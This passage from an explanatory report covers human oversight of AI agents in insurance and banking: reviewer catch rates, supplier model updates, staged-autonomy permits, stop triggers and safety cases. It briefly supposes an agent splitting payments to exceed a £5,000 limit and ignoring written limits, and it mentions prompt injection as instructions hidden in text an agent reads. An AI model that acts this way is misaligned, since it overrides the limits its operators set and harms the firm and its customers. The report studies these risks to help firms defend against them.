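
Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct number whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them reject fewer numbers, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in a fuller statistical model. If Shah can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse, the insurer should expect fewer refusals.

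Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The participants were online workers who spent about nine minutes checking unfamiliar tables, and more than half of the scored figures were wrong. By contrast, a reviewer who handles 24 cases a day, with an error in one of every 200, would come across a mistake about once every eight working days. The experiment can't show how alert she would be by then. It also had no group working without AI suggestions, so some of the misses may be due more to the difficulty of the tables than to trust in the AI.

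A second experiment found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made their own identification first, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, but the task was too different from checking emissions tables for a direct comparison. The study measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they overlooked problems the AI had failed to mention, which a payment reviewer can easily do.

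Professionals may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies that found bias but did the same. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

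Expertise is not a complete defence, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back. This suggests that testing reviewers in their first month may not show how they will perform a year later.

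The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An insurer can't apply a catch rate from any of these studies to Shah, so it has to measure its own reviewers.

### Checking the reviewers

Planting cases with known errors in the reviewers' queue is probably the most informative check. Beck and colleagues' experiment was essentially such a test. If the bank added 40 such cases a day to its 2,000 referrals, reviewing the planted cases would take ten hours a day, and within days the bank would have a reasonable estimate of the share of errors the team catches.

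Judging one reviewer takes much longer. She would see a planted case roughly every two days, so she would need about two months to see 20. If she caught 18, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate would run from about 68% to 99%. Twenty cases are enough to notice someone who approves everything, but not to rank good reviewers.

The choice of planted errors can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. At the rates in the emissions experiment, a bank that planted only confused digits would report a catch rate of 82%, even though its reviewers missed 69% of errors that required knowing the rules. As with automated testers, some of the planted cases should be real past mistakes. The software must also block any planted payment that a reviewer approves.

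Time per decision is easy to record but hard to interpret. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people spent on the whole task and their accuracy. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong. In a fuller model, longer time was associated with better accuracy but also more false alarms, so time may carry some information. It is most useful for spotting approvals made too fast for the reviewer to have read the document, such as an invoice approved in two seconds. A reviewer who takes 20 minutes may have read everything or left her desk, and if her manager sets a minimum time, she can leave the screen open until it passes.

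Override rates, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, are even easier to misread. Suppose reviewers override 18 of 2,000 proposals (0.9%) and never reject a correct one. At least two very different situations would produce that figure.

| | Good agent, alert reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 180 |
| Share caught | 90% | 10% |
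| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Errors approved | 2 | 162 |

The bank can estimate how many proposals were wrong by dividing the number of overrides by the reviewers' catch rate on planted cases. With 18 overrides, a 90% catch rate gives about 20 wrong proposals, while a 10% catch rate gives 180. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If overrides fall after a new release, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have come to trust it and missed more errors. A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. In the emissions experiment, most people rejected the correct figure that looked wrong, and each rejection would have counted as an override.

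A second review of a sample can show whether approvals and overrides were right. The second reviewer should decide from the original documents without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. If two people each catch 31% of a type of error independently, they will both miss about 48% of those errors. The second reviewer will probably miss more if he can see that the agent proposed £910 and Shah approved it. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is.

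Reviewing 100 of the 2,000 referrals a second time would add 25 hours of work a day, or 5%, to the existing workload. The bank should also sample the 8,000 cases that the agent did not refer, because reviewers otherwise never see them and can't catch the errors in them.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop the process, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A job description is weak evidence of that authority, because a reviewer may still hesitate to pause the agent if she needs her manager's permission or if pausing makes her miss her daily target. A record with no stops is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since it could mean either that nothing went wrong or that reviewers were afraid to stop the process.

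The insurer can test this with an unannounced drill. Staff feed a run of obviously wrong payments into a test copy of the system and time how long the clerk takes to stop the payments. At 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, the system sends about four a minute. If she needs 20 minutes to notice the problem and ten more to get permission to act, the live system would have sent about 125 payments. The insurer can remove the ten minutes by letting her stop the agent without permission. If 20 minutes is still too long, it will have to hold payments for longer or reduce what the agent may do alone.

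## Evidence about agents and models bought from suppliers

If the insurer rents the payment agent's model, a clerk can stop the agent to prevent further wrong payments, but the insurer may never learn what caused them. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, decides when to change it and keeps the records of those changes, but the insurer is still responsible for the payments. Legal 500 reports that, under Competition and Markets Authority guidance updated in October 2026, a firm that uses a supplier remains responsible for what its agent does. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA takes the same view of firms that rely on technology vendors or language models.

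How much the insurer can prove by itself depends on whether it rents only the model or buys a finished agent.

| Evidence | Who holds it if the insurer rents the model | Who holds it if the insurer buys the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Insurer | Insurer, for whatever passes through its own systems |
| Permissions in the insurer's systems | Insurer | Insurer |
| Outcomes, such as whether the right garage got the right amount | Insurer | Insurer |
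| Instructions and tool calls | Insurer | Mostly the agent's supplier |
| Training data and methods | Model supplier | Model supplier, often a third company |
| Model changes, internal logs and the supplier's own test results | Model supplier | Split between the two suppliers |

The insurer can establish from its own records that the agent misread an invoice, which payment followed and whether the agent had permission to make it, but not whether the model's supplier changed the model the night before. If the insurer bought a finished agent, the company that sold the agent may not know either.

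### How much firms buy

In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. A bought system was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material. But ten respondents had most of the highly material systems, so the 53% largely reflects what a few big firms buy. The Bank of England put the third-party share at 17% in 2022 and a third in 2024, but it counted use cases rather than systems in those years, so the trend is only approximate.

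For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurance (the supplier's own statements, certificates and reports), according to Legal 500. They may also have tested the systems themselves. Lewis Silkin adds that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. It also asks how much visibility firms realistically need.

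For the payment agent, missing information about how the language model was trained probably matters less than the 24% suggests. Testing the model on invoices would help the insurer predict whether it will misread a particular one, while knowing how it was trained would hardly help. But tests can't cover every rare case, and after a failure the insurer needs to know the cause to correct it. It also needs to know when the model changes.

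### A model update with notice

Suppose the supplier writes to the insurer on 2 March to say that it has a new model available and will retire the current one on 1 May. The agent's requests name a dated version of the model, which engineers call pinning, so the agent stays on the old model until the insurer changes the version named. The supplier may still adjust the safety filters or other software around a pinned model.

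The insurer files the notice and treats the update as a material change. It then runs regression tests, which check whether a system still does correctly what it did before. The old and new models process the same 600 past invoices, with the same instructions and tools. The old model gets 598 right and the new one 597, so they appear about equally accurate.

Comparing the answers case by case shows that the new model corrects both of the old model's mistakes but makes three new ones, all on credit notes, which garages send when they owe the insurer money. It treats these three as bills and pays them. Only 12 of the 600 documents are credit notes, so it gets a quarter of them wrong.

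The second-line reviewer can refuse the update, ask for new instructions and another test, or accept it on condition that every credit note goes to a person. She chooses the third option. The insurer moves 5% of its payments to the new model for a week, then moves the rest. Until 1 May, it can roll back just by changing the version name back.

The old model is unavailable after 1 May. If the new one then proves unacceptable, the insurer has to switch suppliers or have clerks enter payments by hand. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options and understand their reliance on a single model.

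The notice period therefore has to cover more than testing. If the insurer needs five days to test, ten to review the results and 30 to move to another model, it needs at least 45 days' notice. With only 30 days' notice, it could discover that an update was bad but would not have enough time to switch models before the update took effect.

### A model update without notice

Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), which draws on a conference of privacy and AI governance professionals, warns that a vendor may substitute a new model, widen its access to customer information or switch on features that nobody considered in the original review. Existing contracts may not require adequate notice of these changes. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium also described limited visibility of performance changes and update schedules.

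Suppose the supplier replaces the model without telling the insurer, which finds out 25 working days later. At 2,000 payments a day, the untested model has by then handled 50,000. The earlier tests still support the payments made before the change. But if the supplier won't give the date of the change, the insurer can't tell which payments those are, and every payment since its last test is in doubt.

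The insurer's own measures would not reveal the problem. If 95 of its 100 agents have fresh evidence and 40 of those use the supplier's model, the change cuts the share with fresh evidence to 55%. The dashboard still shows 95% because the register lists no change. When the insurer finds out, it must add 40 reviews to the assurance backlog on the same day.

The insurer can narrow the period in doubt by sending the model a fixed set of invoices every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes how the model reads 2% of invoices, a random set of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. Rerunning the same 50 every night won't detect the update if none of them is affected. The insurer also has to measure beforehand how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A sudden shift shows only when the change happened,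 so the supplier still has to explain it.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Suppliers often respond to customers' requests for assurance with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also assesses whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests performed and any exceptions.

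Suppose an agent's supplier has a Type 2 report for January to September. The accountant signs it in November and the insurer reads it in mid-December. If the supplier releases a new version every fortnight, five have gone live since the period ended. Suppliers often fill this gap with a "bridge letter", in which their managers state that nothing important has changed, but no auditor tests that statement.

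What the report excludes can matter more than the dates it covers. A new agent may fall outside the system the report describes. The report may also leave out the controls of companies the supplier depends on, including the one that runs the model. Its conclusions also depend on customers operating certain controls themselves, such as removing access when staff leave. If an insurer neglects those controls, the accountant's clean opinion doesn't cover that failure.

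Even when a report covers processing integrity, the accountant assesses the supplier against the supplier's own commitments. The supplier probably never promised to recognise that separate invoices for parts and labour belong to one repair. Its report could list no faults even though the agent splits payments and exceeds the insurer's £5,000 limit, because the accountant never examined the insurer's process.

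The report is better evidence of whether the insurer can trust the supplier's change notices. If the accountant sampled 25 software changes and three had no recorded approval, the insurer has reason to doubt that the supplier will tell it about every change. The PRA expects banks and insurers to assess whether such reports are adequate for material arrangements, and not to assume that having one is enough (SS2/21, its supervisory statement on outsourcing).

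### Notice and logs by contract

According to Lewis Silkin, firms in the survey said the contract topics they were focusing on included audit rights, transparency about how models behave, incident management and model updates. The list doesn't show whether suppliers grant what firms ask for.

A promise to give notice of "material" changes is weak, because the supplier cannot know what is material to an insurer that pays garages. A small improvement in how the model reads tables could break its handling of credit notes. The insurer would do better to ask for notice of every change to the model, its filters and any instructions the supplier controls, and for a version number in each response. It can then decide which changes need a full review. Legal 500 advises firms to keep the supplier's notices with the decisions they made about them, which would also give an auditor the dates.

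*Managing AI After Approval* points out that investigating an incident may depend on a contractual right to technical records. That right is little help if the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days and the insurer discovers the fault on day 60. The insurer can avoid this by having the logs copied to its own store every day. The supplier may reasonably refuse to include records that would expose its trade secrets or other customers' data, so the insurer should specify the few fields it needs, such as the time, the model version used and any filter action.

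For services that support critical or important functions, the EU's DORA requires financial firms' contracts to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed. A new model that meets every agreed service level but processes credit notes differently might not trigger that duty, so these firms still need a specific clause on model changes.

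### Testing alone or together

The insurer can run acceptance tests without the supplier's permission, and they are the only remedy that examines the model with the insurer's own instructions, tools and documents. But the insurer needs notice or nightly checks to know when to run them, and the tests can't show what the supplier does with the data it receives.

Firms duplicate much of this work because many use the same few models. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the model-supply relationships in the survey. If 100 insurers each tested a new model on 60 different invoices and found no mistakes, each could claim only that the error rate was probably below 4.9%. Pooling the 6,000 results would lower that limit to about 0.05%, if the invoices were representative and the mistakes independent.

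The pooled result would describe how well the model reads invoices in general, so an insurer with unusual instructions or an extra tool would still have to test its own agent. The organisers would also need to remove personal data, and to keep some cases secret so that suppliers couldn't tune their models to the test. One UK effort is at an earlier stage. According to minutes from the Bank of England, a consortium workshop is working with an AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group on how to make the AI supply chain more transparent. Firms could then learn which of their suppliers share a model, but the work is not a shared test.

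### Oversight of critical suppliers

Regulators can obtain information from a supplier that an individual customer can't. The UK's regime for critical third parties came into force on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The first four suppliers, covered from 13 July 2026, were units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* lists the second group as BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

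Tech Monitor reports that these companies must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. The regulators' rules also require them to manage changes to the overseen services systematically, which could make notices more reliable. But according to the government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), oversight covers only services that are systemic for the financial sector. These may not include a cloud company's language models.

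EU regulators named 19 critical providers under DORA in 2025. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported on 2 December 2026 that the list included no AI specialists such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expected AI companies to meet the criteria eventually but gave no timetable.

Both regimes are mainly about keeping services running. Reuters mentions a Google Cloud outage in October that affected several European firms for hours and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. This kind of oversight may well reduce such failures. But a model that starts paying credit notes causes no outage, so the supplier could pass every resilience test that week and the insurer would still need its own 600 documents to find the fault. Hospitals and device makers get even less from these two regimes, which exist to protect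 the financial sector.

### Firms too small to negotiate

A broker with 15 staff can't make a large model supplier rewrite its contract, and may get no reply if it asks for logs. DORA partly addresses this, but only for microenterprises (fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets). A microenterprise may agree with its supplier that an independent third party will exercise its audit rights, and can ask that third party for information at any time. This is more realistic than the firm inspecting a data centre itself, although the supplier appoints the third party.

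The UK FCA's October publication includes guidance for smaller firms in each of the three areas it covers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Under the FCA's proportionate approach, the broker is still responsible for its customers.

The broker has one advantage over the insurer: it makes few enough payments to check them all. If its agent makes 40 payments a day and each takes five minutes to check against the original documents, one person can check them all in under three and a half hours. The insurer would need about 170 hours a day to check its 2,000 payments. The broker can therefore have complete evidence of outcomes without the supplier's help, and it would notice a bad update within a day or so even if nobody announced it.

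The broker still couldn't prove what had changed or obtain the supplier's internal logs. It can choose a product whose standard terms include pinned versions and downloadable records, even if a rival performs slightly better. If no supplier offers those terms, the broker can let the agent prepare payments and have a person check and send each one.

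## Matching autonomy and release speed to the evidence

The small broker whose staff check and send every payment limits its agent's freedom to what the staff can check. A larger firm can do the same in steps, an approach known as staged autonomy. The firm decides in advance what evidence it needs, and gives an agent more permissions, a higher volume of work or more independence only once it has that evidence. It withdraws them when the evidence expires or the agent breaches a limit.

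Unlike an ordinary approval, which lasts until somebody withdraws it, an approval under staged autonomy lapses unless somebody renews the evidence. A delay in testing therefore slows the agent down instead of leaving an untested version operating under an old approval.

### Five levels of autonomy

The Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), offers a scale for the steps, with five levels named after the role left to the human. The scale draws on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The refund examples below are not from the review.

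| Level | The human is | What the AI does | Example | Risks in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Summarises the refund rules for a clerk | Accuracy, and how far to rely on the answer |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Works out a refund with the clerk | Influence that resembles advice, and over-reliance |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the person | Proposes a refund and asks about unclear facts | The same, with weak challenge from the person |
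| 4 | Approver | Prepares or starts actions that the person authorises | Prepares a payment for the clerk to approve | Badly set permissions and safeguards |
| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Pays refunds while staff monitor the results | Consent, accountability, auditability and redress |

Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach level 5. He thinks retail firms will probably automate more when tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and keep stronger controls on actions that are high-value or matter a lot to a customer.

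The scale describes the human's role but not the amount at stake. A level 5 agent that can pay out £20 may do less damage than a level 4 agent whose tired approver passes payments of £50,000. The "observer" role also covers both a clerk who can block a payment in the next ten minutes and a manager who reads a report the next day. A firm therefore has to set limits on value and volume for each agent as well as a level, and decide what evidence it needs before raising that level.

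The FCA's general principle for that decision is the continuous, conditional assurance that Rusu called for in her October speech, as The Paypers (2026) reports. "Continuous" most naturally means that the firm keeps producing evidence while the agent runs, and "conditional" that the agent keeps its permissions only while that evidence supports them. Mills had made a similar point in July, writing that assurance for higher-risk uses "cannot be a one-off exercise".

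The principle comes from a speech rather than a rule, so a firm that adopts it has to choose its own conditions. The FCA's good-practice publication helps a little. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found that firms deploying AI safely had clearly defined escalation triggers, among other features. The FCA also plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agentic finance, which will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

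### A permit for a refund agent

Suppose the insurer receives 600 requests a day for small refunds, mostly for unused premium after a customer cancels a policy. An agent calculates each amount and a clerk approves it, which is level 4. The insurer now wants the agent to pay half of these refunds by itself, which is level 5, so the insurer's second line writes a permit.

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
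| Entry conditions | The current version gets 600 past refunds right, clerks who can't see its answers agree with it on 300 live ones, and staff have rehearsed a stop |
| Value limit | £100 per customer in any 30 days, and £12,000 a day in total |
| Expiry | 30 days after the tests, or at the next material change if that comes sooner |
| Stop trigger | Two wrong refunds in a daily random check of 50, or any attempt to exceed a limit |
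| Fallback | Clerks process refunds by hand |

The £100 limit applies per customer, so the agent can't get around it by splitting a refund in two. The payment system enforces both limits because an agent might not follow a written instruction to stay below them.

Expired tests and the stop trigger have different consequences. If the tests expire, the agent returns to level 4, where it still prepares refunds but a clerk approves each one. If the trigger fires, the agent stops completely. Staff then look for work it left half finished, such as a payment that a customer was told about but that never went out. After investigators have found the cause, someone outside the product team decides when to restart the agent.

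The trigger has to allow for an occasional mistake, because the 600 clean tests are consistent with an error rate of up to about one in 200. At that rate, 22% of the daily checks would find at least one wrong refund, so a trigger set at one wrong refund would stop the agent about once a week. A trigger set at two would stop it about once every eight weeks. If a bad release raised the error rate to 5%, a trigger set at two would stop the agent on the first day 72% of the time and within two days 92% of the time.

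The value limit caps the damage in the meantime:

*Largest loss before a stop = daily limit × days until the firm has evidence and acts on it*

If the insurer's checks take two days, the agent can misdirect at most £24,000, even if every refund is wrong. If faster checks produced the evidence in half a day, the insurer could raise the agent's daily refund limit from £12,000 to £48,000 without risking more money.

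### Release speed

Suppose the permit lets the agent take over the other 300 refunds a day once its current version has passed 500 live checks without a mistake. At 50 checks a day, that takes ten working days. If the insurer updates the agent every fortnight, it would replace each version on the day that version qualified.

*Share of time at the higher volume = 1 − days needed to collect the evidence ÷ days between material changes*

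The agent would spend half its time at the higher volume with a release every four weeks, and three-quarters with one every eight weeks. The insurer could instead double the checks to 100 a day, which would let it release every two weeks and still keep the agent at the higher volume half the time. It would also have to double the daily limit to £24,000, so to keep its largest loss the same, it would need to act on its evidence within one day instead of two.

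Slower releases leave known faults live for longer, so the insurer should release an urgent fix at once and accept a lower volume until the new version has qualified.

Replaying recent requests through the new version can supply some of the evidence before release. This works well for an agent that only reads a form and calculates an amount, but less well for one that talks to customers, because the new version may ask questions whose answers aren't in the old transcripts.

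### Failures too rare to show up

A clean record is good evidence that an agent doesn't make common mistakes, but poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose an agent sends one refund in 50,000 to a stranger's bank account. It has a 99% chance of passing all 500 live checks, and at 600 refunds a day it would then make that mistake about every four months. That is tolerable with a value limit of £100, but might not be at £100,000. The insurer therefore shouldn't raise the limit just because the agent has a good record.

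Fraud weakens the record further, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it. One such trick is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argues that agents' resistance to these attacks is "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. A refund agent that has run for three months without incident may not have attracted any attackers yet. A limit on refunds to newly added bank accounts would help whether or not the agent spots the trick.

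A limit in pounds is not useful for some harms. If the agent could also cancel policies, one mistake might leave a customer driving uninsured without knowing it. By Mills's test of how easily a firm can reverse an action, cancellations should stay at level 4 however good the agent's record is.

For decisions like these, the insurer needs to explain why the failures it can't rule out would be tolerable. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run, the kind that produces the most capable models. Like staged autonomy, the proposal would let work go ahead only if the evidence supports it, but it applies earlier. The insurer can limit its agent to £100 refunds and learn from the results, whereas a developer has to judge a model's dangers while it is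 still being trained.

The insurer could write its own safety case in two pages. It might claim that no fault in the refund agent can misdirect more than £24,000, and support the claim with tests of the payment limits and drills that measure how fast staff react. Somebody with no stake in the release should try to refute the safety case, because a team that has already decided to go ahead can argue persuasively for almost anything.

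### Agents that nobody tested together

Suppose a customer writes that she may sell her car next month. One agent wrongly records this as a cancellation, a second ends her cover, and a refund agent pays her the correct amount for a cancellation. Each agent passed its own tests. The refund agent's tests all started from genuine cancellations, so they could not have revealed the problem, and its log shows that it followed every rule.

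TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain* describes a similar chain in claims handling, where one agent refers a claim for closer review and another recommends withholding payment. It says that compliance staff may understand the policy, technologists the model and operations staff the customer's experience, but nobody sees the whole process. The writer works for UiPath, which sells software for coordinating agents, but the problem doesn't depend on that product.

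The insurer can give the chain its own entry in the register and its own permit. Staff test the chain by entering a false cancellation at the start and checking whether any later step catches it. If any of the three agents changes materially, the existing evidence for both that agent and the chain is no longer valid.

Release timing therefore matters. If each of the three agents changes every fortnight but on different days, the chain changes about every three working days. If testing takes two days after each change, the chain's evidence would be fresh only about 40% of the time. Releasing all three changes together would raise that to 80%. Testing every combination is unrealistic, since even 20 agents form 190 pairs, but the insurer can test the connections it needs and block the rest.

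No firm can run such a test on other companies' agents. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The Bank warned that they could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Stop triggers could add to the problem if many firms set their trading agents to stop after the same fall in prices, because buyers might then disappear just when the market needs them. Mills recommends that regulators monitor the whole system, because no single firm can see these patterns.

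### A fallback that still works

Once the agent pays all 600 daily refunds, the insurer may move its clerks to other jobs. At five minutes per refund, doing the work by hand would take 50 hours a day, which requires nine clerks working six hours each. If only two remain, they can process 144 refunds a day, and stopping the agent for three days would leave 1,368 customers waiting. Managers who know this will hesitate to stop the agent, even when the stop trigger is met.

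Clerks also lose their skills if they stop handling refunds. The insurer could send a random 5% of refunds to clerks who can't see the agent's answer. This would take two and a half hours a day, keep a few people in practice and provide independent results to compare with the agent's. Those few people couldn't handle all the refunds if the agent were stopped for long, so the insurer might also keep a basic program that handles the simplest cases by multiplying the unused days by the daily premium, and leave the difficult ones to the clerks.

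A fallback that looks cheaper, such as a second model supplier or a temporary staffing agency, could work in a drill but fail during an outage at a widely used supplier. Mondaq's *UNGA 81 And Financial Services* (2026) warns of this "concurrency risk", where many firms need the same alternative models, computing capacity or specialists at the same time. According to Lewis Silkin, firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey rated many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving.

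### Who controls the thresholds

In a speech published on 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Financial Policy Committee, compared AI agents with older forms of delegation. Legal 500 reports that he used three case studies to discuss the risk of "principal-agent misalignment", where someone acting for another person pursues different aims. Hall stressed governance, transparency, accountability and agents' compliance with existing rules, and did not call for new regulation.

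In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had sounded less confident about the existing approach. She said that regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human involvement in every action was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Staged autonomy is compatible with both views, because a firm can adopt it under its present duties and reserve human approval for the actions that most need it.

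Hall's comparison is useful because the insurer delegates twice, from the board to a manager and from the manager to the agent. In *The pressure to scale AI is on. Is the oversight ready?*, Wong (2026) describes growing pressure on banks to put AI into production at scale. If a manager's bonus depends on how many refunds the agent handles, she has a reason to call changes immaterial, dismiss stops as false alarms or ask for a trigger of five errors instead of two. The comparison is imperfect because the threat of being fired or fined doesn't restrain software as it can a careless employee, so the firm has to rely more on technical limits.

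The insurer can let the manager tighten a threshold but allow only the second line to loosen one, with the reason recorded before the results come in. It can also tie part of her bonus to refunds that were still correct six months later. Reviewers have the opposite incentive, since they may be blamed for a failure but get little credit for a successful release. To help with this, the insurer can give the second line a deadline of, say, five working days after the agent has met every entry condition to approve the promotion or give a written reason for refusing.

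If 200 agents each needed a monthly permit renewal that took three hours, the second line would spend 600 hours a month on renewals alone, which is full-time work for five people. The insurer could renew permits automatically when the tests pass and reserve human review for increases in autonomy.

UK Finance's *Emerging good practice in responsible AI governance and architecture for UK financial services* also treats scale as a problem. The report was published on 11 November with support from the consultancy PwC. According to Legal 500, the six challenges it identifies include scaling governance and controls, managing third-party risks, overseeing agents, and strengthening accountability and skills. The report sets out practical approaches instead of one model for every firm. That is sensible for a trade body whose members vary widely in size, but it leaves each firm to choose its own entry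 conditions and expiry dates.

### Waiting, and what it costs customers

The Bank Policy Institute argues that risk management for agents is not "sufficiently developed" to give them access to customers' accounts. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings* reports similar caution from Leong Yung Chee, the chief financial officer of the Singaporean bank UOB, who called such access inevitable, but only "within bounds". He added that new technology arrives before the bank can experiment with the previous version. Waiting also lets a firm learn from other firms' mistakes and spares customers harm from an experiment they never chose to join.

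Both arguments are mainly about outside agents that customers choose, which a bank can't test, cap or roll back. UOB runs about 30 agents internally, for tasks such as screening customers and detecting fraud. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep rival software away from their customers' accounts, though that doesn't make the security concern wrong.

Mills argues that customers lose out under present arrangements. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, 30% have life or income protection insurance, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. One percentage point more interest on that money would be worth £3 billion a year. These figures show how large the gaps are but not how far AI would close them, since people leave money in these accounts for many reasons and can already switch without an agent.

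Controls cause some delay. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised, several participants said that legally required data protection assessments had slowed their AI deployments. But those assessments exist to protect customers, so the delay is a loss to customers only if they could have had the same protection sooner.

The insurer can estimate the harm from delaying the refund agent by comparing the agent's error rate with its clerks'. If clerks get one refund in 100 wrong and the agent gets one in 200 wrong, then at 600 refunds a day, each day of delay means three extra mistakes, as well as slower payments. The insurer should also compare error rates for different groups of customers, because the agent could do better on average but still make most of its mistakes on customers with unusual policies. If the agent does better for every group, starting small with a £100 limit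 is easier to defend than waiting another six months. The case for waiting is much stronger when an outside agent logs in with a customer's password, because the bank may not know it is dealing with software.
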